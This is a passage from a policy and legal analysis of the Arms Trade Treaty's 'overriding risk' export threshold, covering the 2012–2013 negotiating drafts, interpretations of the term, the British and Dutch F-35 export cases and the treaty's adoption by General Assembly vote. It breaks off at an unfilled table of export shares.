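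Negotiators then met behind closed doors over the weekend. According to a copy that Acheson obtained, the resulting text let states "balance the risk against the security imperatives associated with authorizing the transfer". Acheson thought drafters had changed the criteria section to accommodate American concerns. This draft is the least well attested. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the ATT negotiating conference* lists a criteria text dated 23 July, which supports the existence of a new draft, but the quoted phrase depends on Acheson's copy. If the quotation is accurate, the United States had obtained an explicit balancing clause three days after refusing a presumption.

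On Tuesday 24 July, García Moritán released the first consolidated draft. Article 4 said that if the exporter's assessment "constitutes a substantial risk, the State Party shall not authorize the transfer". The American gun blog The Truth About Guns reposted the draft as *Full Text Draft U.N. Arms Trade Treaty*, and *Options versus obligations* (Acheson, 2012) describes the same wording in the next day's newsletter. These two sources had very different readers and aims, so their agreement is good evidence of what the draft contained.

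This was the only draft of the July conference to prohibit exports when the risk was substantial, but several phrases gave exporters room to approve a sale. The risk had to be substantial "in the view of the authorizing State Party", and the state could consider measures to reduce it before deciding. The criteria, which were otherwise a list of harms, also included a possible benefit, whether the export would "contribute to peace and security". Acheson feared that exporters would weigh this benefit against the danger of war crimes. Nigeria and Uruguay suggested asking instead whether the arms would "be used to undermine peace and security", so that the criterion could only count against an export.

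### What changed in two days

Nearly 60 delegations commented on the draft that Tuesday. According to the United Nations' press summary, *Arms Trade Treaty Conference Yields Composite 'Working Document'*, the American representative said the draft could become "both ambitious and realistic". The United States objected mainly to the inclusion of munitions. It also wanted to look further at the provisions on exports, imports and transhipment, and insisted that states adopt the treaty and any later amendments by consensus. The summary does not mention a specific American objection to "substantial risk", but it condenses a long debate, and the request to re-examine the export provisions could have included that threshold.

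The next draft came out on Thursday. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *The draft of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2012), a state that found an "overriding risk" of one of the listed harms "shall not authorize the export". Woolcott confirms that this text introduced the concept of overriding risk to the negotiations.

The word now had a different effect than it had on 16 July. Suppose an exporter estimates a 40% chance that a buyer will use its weapons for serious violations of the law of war, and everyone agrees that 40% is substantial. Under the 16 July text, the exporter would normally refuse the sale and would need weighty reasons to approve it. Under the 24 July text, it would have to refuse. Under the 26 July text, it could approve the sale if it judged that the benefits to peace and security outweighed the risk. Acheson (2012), in *Demanding more from an arms trade treaty*, read the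 26 July wording this way because a separate paragraph of the draft required exporters to assess the contribution to peace and security.

Other changes made the draft stricter. The 24 July draft required the exporting state to assess whether the arms "would" be used for the listed harms, and the 26 July draft changed this to "could". The new draft also dropped the phrase "in the view of the authorizing State Party", although the exporting state still made the finding. The United States had wanted to remove ammunition, but the new draft kept it and required states to apply the risk assessment to ammunition exports. The earlier draft had only required them to control munitions as far as necessary to stop exporters getting round the rules on weapons.

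Some changes went the other way. Offences under treaties on organised crime had been a possible ground for refusal, but now the exporter only had to consider "feasible measures" to prevent them. Amendments could now be adopted only by consensus, as the United States had asked. According to Acheson, the previous draft would also have allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt them.

It is unclear who suggested moving the word "overriding" so that it described the risk. Amnesty International's *Hopes raised for strong Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) reported that the White House, France and the United Kingdom were understood to have been closely involved in the revisions. Amnesty welcomed the new draft and thought it fixed several potentially serious flaws, so it had no obvious motive to blame these governments. Several diplomats also told the Arms Control Association that the draft included major American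 proposals and avoided the American "redlines". These accounts make it fairly likely that the new threshold was written with the United States in mind, but they do not show that the United States proposed it. France also had its own reasons to protect its arms industry.

The American delegation then asked for more time, and the conference ended without a treaty.

### The final conference in March 2013

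When the General Assembly called a second conference, it made the draft of 26 July 2012 the basis for further work. This weakened the bargaining position of the states that wanted "substantial". Drafts had been open to frequent rewriting in July, and "overriding risk" was one day old when the first conference closed. In March 2013 it was the starting point, and negotiators had only nine working days to change it. States that preferred "overriding" could keep it by doing little more than refusing to change the text.

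Most of the delegations that spoke on the point still tried to replace it, usually with "substantial". Some preferred "clear", which the European Union's rules and earlier proposals already used. Weizmann's 2010 background paper for an ICRC symposium listed the criteria that states suggested most often, including a ban on transfers where there were "substantial grounds for believing there is a clear risk" of misuse. In March 2013, 103 states joined a statement calling for a stronger treaty.

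Prizeman named Iran, France and the United States as the three open supporters of "overriding". Iran later blocked the treaty, while France and the United States voted for it. The Small Arms Survey confirms that the United States strongly supported the word. Other governments may have been content with it but had no need to say so while someone else was defending it, so counting speeches probably understates support for the permissive threshold.

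Woolcott, who replaced García Moritán as president, issued three drafts and describes each as stronger than the last. He appointed facilitators to find out where agreement was possible, and some of their discussions showed that a provision could not be developed much further. Woolcott, who is well placed to judge but is defending a text he wrote, thinks the treaty was "as strong as it could be" while still holding the different interests together.

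His claim that the drafts grew stronger holds up against the official documents, except on the export threshold.

| Provision | Draft of 26 July 2012 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Export threshold | "Overriding risk" | "Overriding risk" |
| Prohibition for the gravest crimes | Transfers "for the purpose of facilitating" them | Transfers made with "knowledge" that the arms would be used in them |
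| Organised crime offences | Consider measures to avoid them | Ground for refusal |
| Gender-based violence | Consider measures to avoid it | Exporter must take the risk into account |
| Amendments | Consensus only | Three-quarters majority as a last resort |

Campaigners were still unsure how to judge the result. ATT Monitor's *A tale of two treaties* (2013) argued that the negotiations had already helped establish norms against irresponsible transfers, then asked whether the latest draft would help or hinder those norms. A permissive threshold can do harm if governments that used to apply a stricter one start to treat it as the accepted standard.

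### How the rule on atrocities became stricter

The second row of the table is the best evidence that a consensus rule does not always produce permissive wording. Both drafts of late July 2012 prohibited a transfer only if the state authorized it "for the purpose of facilitating" genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Exporters almost never have that purpose. A government that sold rifles to a militia it knew was about to massacre a village could say that its purpose was to earn money.

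The final treaty prohibits a transfer if the state has "knowledge", when it approves the transfer, that the weapons would be used for such crimes. The government in this example would now have to refuse. The new article also names attacks directed against civilians, which the July drafts did not. However, the Small Arms Survey points out that it does not specifically mention serious violations of Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum rules for civil wars. The July drafts had named these violations.

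The chair's paper of 3 July 2012, as Acheson summarised it, required states to prohibit a transfer if the arms "will be used" to commit grave breaches of the law of war, and did not mention anyone's purpose. The purpose test therefore weakened the rule, and delegates later partly reversed that change. The ICRC had criticised the test as "very restrictive" and inaccurate as a statement of existing law, and proposed prohibiting any transfer that "would facilitate" these crimes. That wording would have made the exporter's state of mind irrelevant. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from ATT negotiating conference II* includes at least one proposal on the article that states submitted at the final conference.

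Existing law may explain why no state with a veto insisted on the purpose test. The Small Arms Survey traces the word "knowledge" to articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another to commit an unlawful act is itself responsible. If most governments already accepted this principle, they would have gained very little by blocking the new wording. In the previous section's model, the outcome without an agreement was already fairly strict for the gravest crimes, but close to no common limit for ordinary export decisions.

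The knowledge test also restricts exporters less than a threshold of "substantial risk" would, because it applies only when a government is close to certain about what will happen, which is rare in licensing decisions. "Substantial risk" would have affected exporters' regular sales to allies with poor human rights records. A delegation could defend "overriding" as security policy, but any delegation would have been embarrassed to argue for the freedom to supply a known genocide. Consensus therefore permitted a stricter rule for these rare cases, while a strict threshold for regular sales was harder to get.

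### Whether consensus or American power decided the threshold

After July 2012, campaigners tended to blame the consensus rule. Oxfam's *Finishing the job* argued that the treaty was too important for any one state to have a veto, and that most states wanted a robust text. But the United States was a major exporter as well as having a veto, so even a conference that could vote might have offered it "overriding risk" to keep it in the treaty.

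Drafters clearly paid more attention to some potential objections than to others. If the veto alone had determined the text, the threshold should have matched the wishes of the most reluctant participant, which was probably not the United States. Acheson reported that a few governments were sceptical of having a list of criteria at all, and that Egypt and Pakistan kept asking who would judge the risk and on what information. The treaty still has a list of criteria and a duty to refuse some exports. In March 2013 the conference president put the text forward even though Iran, North Korea and Syria disliked it enough to block it.

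The concessions of 26 July show the same pattern. On 24 July, China said it would accept no mention of humanitarian or human rights law unless non-interference was one of the treaty's principles or criteria. Brazil and others complained that the draft had dropped principles such as territorial integrity and the non-use of force. Two days later, the list of principles included all of these, along with respect for states' interest in acquiring weapons, and the references to humanitarian and human rights law remained. These governments had changed the treaty's guiding principles, whereas the American position on balancing seems to have affected the rule for when an export must stop.

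American influence had limits, however. The United States had said that it would never accept "shall not", then voted for a treaty that contained it. It also failed to keep ammunition out, though the Small Arms Survey attributes the treaty's weaker rules on ammunition to opposition from the United States, Russia and others. It won its demand for consensus on amendments in July 2012 but lost it in March 2013. The concession on "shall not" may have been minor, since "overriding" arguably lets an exporter weigh the risk before the prohibition applies. The concession on amendments was more substantial, because a later majority could adopt changes that the United States opposed, though it could not impose them on a party that rejected them.

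It is also uncertain whether a vote would have produced "substantial". At least 77 states wanted exports refused at this level of risk: the 74 states of July 2012, plus Australia, Costa Rica and Japan. Under a two-thirds rule, 77 votes are enough only if no more than 115 states vote for or against. Many states that had not signed the statement might have supported the change. Others might have opposed it or abstained because they did not want to lose the United States, and perhaps Russia and China. Woolcott notes that the five permanent members and Germany were the six largest suppliers of major weapons in the mid-1990s, so a treaty that the permanent members rejected could have missed much of the trade.

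The events of 2013 offer a partial test of the consensus rule's effect, because delegates knew that the General Assembly could adopt the treaty by vote if consensus failed. Thomas Countryman, the head of the American delegation, said in remarks Bromund quotes that this alternative had made delegates concentrate on an effective treaty instead of a "lowest common denominator" one. The possibility of a vote may help explain why so many provisions became stricter between the two conferences, but "overriding" stayed in the text. Supporters could in principle have changed the word when they took the treaty to the Assembly, but they kept the text as it was, and the United States was one of the states presenting the resolution. At that stage the United States, like Iran, North Korea and Syria, no longer had a veto. The wish to keep American support and the danger of reopening a finished text explain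 the word's survival better than the consensus rule does.

The consensus rule probably mattered more at the beginning. American market power helped to secure it as a condition in 2009, and it gave the United States a veto, which helped it obtain wording that might not have won a majority. The resulting draft became the basis for the second conference, where a group that wanted "substantial" had little time to change it. If the 2012 conference had been able to vote, it might well have adopted "substantial" as the threshold, but the United States might not have attended, because it had offered to take part only under consensus. Acheson warned at the time that the United States was unlikely to ratify the treaty however weak its provisions were, in which case the other states would have made the concession and received little in return.

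## What “overriding risk” requires and how it has been applied

When the Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014, export licensing officials had to work out what "overriding" required. Suppose a company applies to its government for a licence to sell 100 armoured vehicles to an army that is fighting rebels and has shelled villages in the past. A licensing officer in a state party would assess the application under Article 6, then Article 7.

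### From application to decision

The officer starts with the prohibitions in Article 6. The government must refuse if the sale would break a United Nations arms embargo or another international agreement it has joined. The Small Arms Survey points out that these two rules only restate duties that states already had. The government must also refuse if it knows the buyer would use the vehicles for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Knowing about past shelling probably doesn't amount to knowing what the army will do with these particular vehicles, so the application is likely to pass this stage.

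Article 7 then requires the officer to assess whether the vehicles "would contribute to or undermine peace and security", and whether anyone "could" use them to commit or facilitate four kinds of harm: a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, a serious violation of human rights law, a terrorist offence, or an offence of transnational organised crime. The last two count only if the exporting state has joined the relevant convention, so two exporters may have to consider different offences for the same sale. The officer must take account of relevant factors, including information from the importing government, but the treaty names no other source that the officer must consult.

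The word "could" sets a low bar for including a harm in the assessment. An army at war could almost always use armoured vehicles unlawfully, so the officer will nearly always record some risk. The outcome therefore depends on the remaining steps.

The officer next looks for measures that would reduce the risk. The treaty gives confidence-building measures and joint programmes with the importing state as examples, and leaves the choice to the two governments. They might agree on training in the law of war or on inspections of the bases where the army keeps the vehicles. If the officer estimates a 60% chance of serious violations and expects training to halve it to 30%, a test that requires refusal only above 50% would then allow the sale, although the exporter makes this estimate before anyone can know whether the training works.

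The government must refuse the sale if an "overriding risk" of one of the listed consequences remains. Otherwise, it may approve the sale, but the treaty does not require it to.

Suppose the government approves the licence, and the army shells another village when only half of the vehicles have shipped. Article 7 encourages the government to reassess its decision if it learns of relevant new information, but doesn't require it to. According to the Small Arms Survey, whether the government can then withdraw the licence depends on its own procedures and its agreements with the buyer.

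India, a major arms importer, wanted protection against this kind of cancellation, so Article 26 bars using the treaty as grounds for voiding a defence cooperation agreement between two parties. Switzerland and Liechtenstein have declared that they read this as a rule for private lawsuits, and that a party must still apply the treaty whatever it has promised in such an agreement.

### Diversion and gender-based violence

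The officer must also assess the risk of diversion, meaning that the vehicles end up with someone the exporter didn't authorise. Article 11 requires the exporting state to consider ways of reducing this risk and mentions refusal as one possible response, but doesn't make it compulsory. A government could be nearly certain that the buyer will resell the vehicles to a militia and still approve the sale, unless it also found an overriding risk of one of the harms in Article 7, such as the militia using them to attack civilians.

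The treaty similarly requires the exporter to take into account the risk that the arms will facilitate gender-based violence, but doesn't mention such violence in the duty to refuse. In practice the gap may be fairly small, because rape by soldiers during a war is already a serious violation of the law of armed conflict and can trigger refusal on that ground. Iceland's delegate made the same point to the UN General Assembly when the treaty was adopted, and added that where neither humanitarian nor human rights law covers the violence, a state must still take care that the arms do not reach a group, such as a militia, that commits it.

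About 100 delegations had supported a binding rule on gender-based violence, and no earlier agreement on arms transfers had mentioned it. The Small Arms Survey nevertheless thinks that insisting on a separate paragraph had a drawback, because naming such violence as an example of a serious violation would have tied it directly to the duty to refuse.

### Three readings of "overriding"

Governments and lawyers have proposed at least three ways to decide whether a risk is overriding. One is a plain likelihood test, which sets a fixed limit on *p*, the probability of misuse that remains after any measures to reduce it. "Substantial risk" and "clear risk" are both likelihood tests, though neither has an official number.

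Under Switzerland's proposed reading, the exporter refuses when the harm is more likely than not (*p* > 0.5). A balancing test requires refusal only when the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is greater than the benefit, *B*.

The table applies these tests to four imaginary exports, with the likelihood test set at 0.3.

| *p* | *H* | *B* | Likelihood test | Swiss reading | Balancing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
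| 0.9 | 10 | 12 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The export in the top row is the kind Liechtenstein objected to during the negotiations. Misuse is almost certain, but the expected harm is 0.9 × 10 = 9, less than the benefit of 12.

The bottom two rows come up less often in the debate. If an export brings little benefit, a balancing test can require refusal at a probability of harm that the Swiss reading would allow. An exporter that estimated harms and benefits honestly might therefore refuse some sales that would pass the Swiss test. But the exporting government makes both estimates itself, and it usually has some reason to want the sale.

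The treaty's text gives considerable support to the balancing test. In ordinary English, an "overriding" risk is one that matters more than other considerations, and Article 7 mentions one such consideration, the possible contribution to peace and security. On this reading, the officer could not count jobs or profits as benefits. But keeping an ally armed arguably contributes to peace and security, so the restriction may not exclude much.

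The ICRC (2013) reached the same view of the July 2012 draft, which combined the same terms. It saw "a real danger" that states would permit exports despite a high risk of serious violations, and recommended "substantial" instead. It added that an agreement allowing exports despite a clear risk of war crimes would contradict positions governments had taken at three Red Cross and Red Crescent conferences since 2003.

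There is also a textual argument against balancing. The duty to refuse arises from an overriding risk of "negative consequences", which don't include a contribution to peace. On this reading, the officer could compare the chance that a harm will occur with the chance that it won't, and ignore benefits. The Small Arms Survey considers both interpretations possible.

The Swiss reading ignores how bad the harm would be, so it could allow an export with a 45% chance of a massacre but not one with a 55% chance of a much smaller violation. It is also unclear how to treat several risks at once. If an export carries three independent risks, each with a probability of 30%, none is more likely than not, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Switzerland's declaration refers to "any of the negative consequences", which could support either refusing or approving this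 export.

However, Switzerland says only that the term "encompasses" a duty to refuse when harm is more likely than not, so the duty could also apply at lower probabilities.

### Translations and declarations

The treaty's six official language versions have equal legal authority. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, Liechtenstein's delegate, Stefan Barriga, used the translations to argue against balancing. He conceded that the English term was vague, but said the French version referred to a "preponderant" risk, the Spanish to a "manifest" one and the Russian, as far as his delegation knew, to a "significant" one. He concluded that an exporter should consider only the listed harms.

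His argument weakened within months, because the United Nations changed two of those three translations. It corrected the Spanish text on 19 August 2013 and the Russian text on 13 September, according to its status list for the treaty. The Small Arms Survey translates the new Spanish wording as "preponderant risk" and the Russian as "absolute risk". The Arabic version means roughly "high risk", and the Chinese one a risk "above all risks".

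An officer working from the Arabic text could reasonably refuse an export that an officer working from the Russian text would approve. Under the general law of treaties, when equally authoritative versions differ, the reader should look for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. "Preponderant" fits the Swiss reading quite well, since in American civil courts a "preponderance of the evidence" means that something is more likely true than not. "High" and "absolute" are harder to reconcile.

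Several governments recorded their own interpretation when they joined. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces these declarations with their dates (Verdragenbank, *Wapenhandelsverdrag*). New Zealand declared on 2 September 2014 that "overriding risk" requires it to decline an export whenever it finds a "substantial risk" of a listed harm. Liechtenstein declared on 16 December that the test is whether such harm is more likely than not, and Switzerland lodged the same text on 30 January 2015.

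The same three governments declared that the war crimes in Article 6 include serious violations of Common Article 3, which sets rules for civil wars and which the final text omits. In the armoured vehicles example, the prohibition would then cover serious abuses against captured rebels.

These declarations bind only the governments that made them. They could influence the treaty's accepted meaning if enough parties shared them, and the Small Arms Survey expected in 2014 that many states would treat "overriding" as "substantial". But by 2026, only these three of the treaty's 118 parties had lodged a declaration about the term. Kazakhstan declared how it understood the Russian word for "diversion" but did not address "absolute risk". China's declaration deals only with Hong Kong and Macao.

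The lack of declarations isn't strong evidence that other parties balance risks against benefits, because a state that already applies a stricter national test has little need to announce how it reads a looser one. But the lack of declarations does mean that campaigners and courts have no record of broad agreement on a strict reading to rely on.

### Stricter tests in national law

Parties may apply a stricter test than the treaty's. The American delegate told the General Assembly that the treaty "sets a floor, not a ceiling", according to the United Nations' press summary of the debate, *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’ to Arms Trade*.

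Canada wrote a "substantial risk" test into law in 2018, when its parliament amended the Export and Import Permits Act so that the country could join the treaty, which it did in 2019. The foreign minister must refuse a permit if, after considering measures to reduce the danger, he or she finds a substantial risk that the export would lead to one of the listed harms. The Canadian list also includes serious acts of gender-based violence, so in Canada that risk alone can require refusal. The minister still decides whether a risk is substantial, and could underestimate it just as an official applying the treaty could.

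European Union members must apply the "clear risk" test in the Common Position, the Union's arms export rules. The United Kingdom has a similar test in its Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, a statement of government policy. When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, British and Dutch officials therefore had to consider both the treaty's "overriding risk" standard and the "clear risk" standard in their other rules. Campaigners in both countries went to court over parts for the F-35, an American-designed fighter jet that Israel flies. Companies in several countries make its parts, so British and Dutch components could reach Israel through a shared supply system.

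### The British F-35 case

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, brought its case in December 2023, when the British government still allowed arms exports to Israel. On 2 September 2024, the government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025), the government reasoned that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of armed conflict, and that there was therefore a clear risk that it might use the equipment to commit or facilitate serious violations.

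The suspension covered 30 licences but left out F-35 parts. Ministers argued that withdrawing from the programme would have a "profound and immediate impact" on national security and would damage American confidence in the United Kingdom and NATO, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. Al-Haq challenged this exemption.

The High Court dismissed the claim on 30 June 2025. The judges accepted that Israel could use the parts to breach humanitarian law, but held that the decision belonged to a government answerable to parliament and voters. According to GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*, the court thought the minister faced a "blunt choice" between accepting the exemption and leaving the F-35 programme altogether. On 12 November, three Court of Appeal judges refused Al-Haq permission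 to appeal, according to a press summary of *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025).

The wording of the Arms Trade Treaty was unlikely to affect the result because British courts generally can't enforce a treaty unless parliament has made it part of domestic law. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) explains in *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* that the judges treated the Arms Trade Treaty as unincorporated. They also declined to decide whether the exemption met the government's own licensing criteria. CAAT opposes the exports, but its account fits the High Court's view that the question was for ministers.

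The Global Legal Action Network, which supported Al-Haq's case, stresses in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the judges found only that a court could not decide the matter. They did not find that the exports were compatible with humanitarian law.

The government's decision looks much like a balancing test. It found a clear risk of serious violations but let a security benefit outweigh that risk for one category of goods, even though its criteria use the term "clear risk". This suggests that a government can weigh benefits even under strict wording if nobody can stop it.

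### The Dutch F-35 case

Dutch courts had more law to apply, because Dutch export law bars any licence that international obligations forbid. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) notes that these obligations include the Arms Trade Treaty and the Common Position.

Three Dutch organisations sued the government in late 2023 over exports of F-35 parts to Israel and lost in the district court. On 12 February 2024, the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the government to stop the exports. According to NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts*, an article in a Dutch law journal, the court based its order on a "clear risk" of serious violations under the second criterion of the Common Position. The judges did not need to find that the risk was "overriding".

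Government lawyers argued that a Dutch ban was practically meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts to Israel anyway, WorldECR (2025) reported. If they were right, Dutch refusals would have prevented little harm. But both tests require the exporter to assess how the buyer might use the arms, not how much extra harm the export would cause. If exporters could justify a sale by pointing to another supplier, they would rarely have to refuse one.

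The Supreme Court overturned the export ban on 3 October 2025, holding that the appeal court was not entitled to assess the risk itself. But the minister still had to reassess the licence within six weeks and determine whether the exports posed a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law, according to the court's summary (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2025). If the minister found such a risk, the minister would have to suspend or revoke the licence.

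The ruling also bears on reassessment, the weakest step in Article 7. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a Dutch academic article on the case, reports that the court found that neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the Common Position requires a government to reassess a licence when circumstances change. But a government that chooses to reassess must apply the international criteria. The Dutch minister had already chosen to reassess, so could not use a looser test.

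Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court for focusing on the wording of these agreements and giving much less attention to their purpose. A reading based on purpose might have produced a duty to reassess, since a licence can last for years while conditions in the buyer's country get much worse. But the drafters chose the word "encouraged", and reading it as an obligation would have bound the parties to a stricter treaty than the one they joined.

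The new assessment left the exports suspended. PAX, one of the three organisations that sued, announced in *Crucial victory export of F-35 parts to Israel remains prohibited* that the government still recognised a clear risk.

The British and Dutch governments applied nearly the same words to the same aircraft, with opposite results. A likely reason is that Dutch law made "clear risk" a condition the minister had to satisfy, while British courts left ministers to decide how their own criteria applied. Neither case established what "overriding risk" means.

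### Evidence on the treaty's effect

Researchers who follow the treaty disagree about whether it has changed exports. Borja Álvarez Martínez, a postgraduate researcher at the University of Manchester, argued in an article for 360info that it lacks the substance to affect export practice directly. He thinks governments generally approve arms exports despite humanitarian concerns, unless a sale would do them serious political harm. He summarised other research and gave no data of his own on licences before and after the treaty.

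Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, is more positive. She credits the treaty with prompting many countries to adopt or improve national rules, which has probably raised everyday standards. Stohl consulted for the United Nations during the negotiations, so she may be inclined to view the treaty favorably. She also wrote, ten years after the treaty took effect, that it was arguably too early to judge its wider impact, that the treaty contains no numerical measures of success, and that lives saved by transfers that never happened are hard to count.

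A convincing test would have to compare parties with similar exporters that didn't join, before and after the parties joined. If sales to governments with records of serious abuse fell from 30% to 24% of the parties' exports, and from 30% to 27% of the other exporters', the treaty could explain about three percentage points of the parties' six-point fall. That estimate would still be uncertain, because governments that join may already have been planning to export more carefully. Wars also change who buys weapons, and export figures don't include sales that a company never proposed because it expected a refusal.

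Market shares limited how much a stricter word in the treaty could have changed. Álvarez Martínez reported that states outside the treaty made more than 60% of the world's arms exports. More than a quarter of the remainder came from the European Union and the United Kingdom, which already had stricter rules. "Overriding risk" could therefore have been the strictest common standard for less than 30% of exports. A stricter word would have most directly affected this share, which includes exports from parties such as Brazil, China and South Korea.

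### Whether a stricter word would have changed exports

Writing "substantial risk" into the treaty would have changed little at first for exporters that already apply a stricter test. It might have mattered later, because governments can weaken their own rules. According to Álvarez Martínez, the British government significantly downgraded the legal force of its rules after a prominent legal challenge to its arms exports. A stricter treaty threshold would have limited how far a party could weaken its rules without breaking its international obligations, even if its own courts couldn't enforce those obligations.

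The United States, the exporter that fought hardest for the word "overriding", isn't bound by it. In July 2019, it notified the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party to the treaty and had no legal obligations from its signature. Its officials can still weigh risks against benefits as they did before the negotiations, and could have done so even if the treaty had used "substantial" instead.

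The Dutch case is the best evidence that wording can matter. Once the minister found a clear risk, the licence could not remain in force. If "overriding risk" had been the only test in Dutch law, the government could have accepted the same evidence and argued that the F-35 programme's contribution to security outweighed the risk. The campaigners might still have won, but they would have had to persuade a court either to reject the balancing reading or to second-guess a minister's judgment about national security.

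This makes the threshold most important in countries where someone other than the licensing ministry can enforce it. Lustgarten (2015), a legal scholar at Oxford, argued soon after the treaty took effect that efforts to control the arms trade should focus more on how each country implements the rules in its law and administration than on international law. The F-35 cases largely support him. But a national judge willing to enforce a treaty still has to apply its negotiators' wording, and "overriding" gives a reluctant government a stronger argument than "substantial" would have.

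## Adoption by vote and who joins afterwards

The Arms Trade Treaty failed twice under the consensus rule before the General Assembly adopted it by vote. Different states blocked it each time, and none cited the words "overriding risk" as a reason.

### The failures of 2012 and 2013

On 27 July 2012, the last day of the first Arms Trade Treaty conference, more than 90 governments expected to adopt the draft released the day before. Thomas Countryman, the head of the American delegation, then announced that the United States needed more time. Russia and a handful of other delegations soon asked for more time too. According to Zughni and Kimball in *Bid to Craft Arms Trade Treaty Stalls*, no delegation had publicly ruled out consensus until then, although supporters had worried that Algeria, Egypt, Iran, North Korea or Syria would block it.

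India had insisted on a clause protecting defence cooperation agreements, but Countryman thought it was broad enough to undermine the treaty's standards. He also found a prohibition based on a state's "relevant international obligations" too ambiguous, and wanted changes to the rules on arms in transit. He did not dispute the criteria for refusing an export, so the United States had obtained a threshold it could accept. It still stopped the treaty, partly because it considered the defence cooperation clause too permissive.

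Domestic politics probably contributed. The day before, 51 senators had told President Obama that they would oppose ratifying any treaty that did not explicitly recognise lawful activities involving firearms. After the talks collapsed, a Western diplomat told the Associated Press that nothing more was likely to happen until after the American elections in November.

The State Department asked for a second round of negotiations, again by consensus, and did not support taking the treaty to the General Assembly. France wanted the Assembly to build on the July draft, whose achievements it said "must be preserved".

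At the second conference, Woolcott presented his final text on 27 March 2013 and allowed a day for governments to lobby one another. When he moved to adopt it, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. The United Nations press summary *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* records their reasons.

Iran complained that the treaty did not ban transfers to aggressors, ignored the rights of peoples under foreign occupation, and exempted weapons that a state moves abroad for its own forces. It also thought the treaty gave exporters too much freedom to judge importers. North Korea agreed, and objected in particular to the provisions on arms embargoes and human rights. Syria wanted a ban on arming rebels and other non-state groups, and claimed that more than 120 countries had asked for a reference to "unauthorized end users".

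These governments had other reasons to dislike the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly* points out that Iran and North Korea were under United Nations arms embargoes, and that Syria's government needed Russian and Iranian weapons to fight an uprising. Several Western diplomats thought the treaty's prohibition on knowingly supplying weapons for war crimes would have barred those deliveries. But the stated objections were not just pretexts, because governments that did not block the treaty raised some of them too. Russia, India and Brazil all regretted that the treaty did not ban arming non-state groups.

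The three governments' concerns were quite different from the American ones that had shaped the threshold. The United States wanted to be free to approve exports that it thought served security. Iran and North Korea feared that exporters would refuse to sell to them. A strict threshold would have made refusals more likely, which may be why Iran had supported "overriding". An even more permissive threshold would not have addressed the three governments' complaints about aggression, occupation and embargoes.

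Under a consensus rule, a concession that satisfies one state leaves every other state's veto in place. Some demands may also have conflicted. Syria accused supporters of the text of arming its opponents, and said this was why they resisted a ban on supplying non-state groups. If Syria was right, adding the ban might have won over Syria but lost some of the treaty's sponsors.

### The vote of 2 April 2013

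Kenya, speaking for itself and 11 other states, proposed sending the text to the General Assembly. The United States was among them, although it had opposed this route eight months earlier. By midnight, 90 countries had joined the effort.

The Assembly adopted the treaty five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Some sources give 156 votes and 22 abstentions because, as the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page explains, Angola and Cape Verde said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour.

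The vote came after the wording had been negotiated, so it did not restore "substantial risk". Woolcott told the Assembly that each of his drafts had represented "what might command consensus" at the end of the conference, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'*. The Assembly voted on the last of those drafts. Chile's delegate, who voted for it, called it a "minimum common denominator".

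Governments that liked most of the treaty also had a practical reason not to reopen the text, since they risked losing more than they gained. If New Zealand could propose replacing "overriding" with "substantial", Syria or India could propose a ban on arming non-state groups. If Syria was right that the ban had 120 supporters, that amendment might well have passed.

Several governments objected to adoption by vote. Egypt abstained because it considered the procedure a "dangerous precedent" for disarmament agreements. China gave a similar reason and warned that a treaty concluded without consensus would never become universal. The United States voted in favour but said that the consensus rule remained important to it.

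China nevertheless joined the treaty in 2020, so at least one major exporter's objection to the vote did not last.

### What the concession to Washington bought

The United States, the largest arms exporter, signed the treaty on 25 September 2013. Only three states had opposed the treaty, so it would have passed without the US vote, but the signature suggested that the United States might eventually accept the treaty's rules.

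Ratification was always unlikely. It requires two thirds of the Senate, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 can prevent it, and 51 had already threatened to. Their letter was about gun ownership, whereas the negotiators had accepted "overriding risk" as a concession to the executive branch, which wanted to keep control of its export decisions and could sign the treaty but not ratify it.

The US Senate never approved the Arms Trade Treaty, so the United States never became a party to it. In April 2019, President Trump nevertheless announced at the National Rifle Association's annual meeting that the United States would withdraw, as Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues recount in *Signed but Not Sealed*. The formal notice followed in July.

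The UN Treaty Collection, the official record, lists 130 signatories and 118 parties. Of the signatories, 105 have ratified and 25, including the United States, have not. Another 13 states became parties without signing. Published counts differ mainly because some add these 13 to the signatories, which gives 143. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026), a presentation by the head of the treaty's secretariat, still listed 118 parties in late August.

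The table shows this record alongside shares of arms exports from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), published by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that tracks the arms trade.

| Exporter | Share of major arms exports, 2021–25 | Position on the Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
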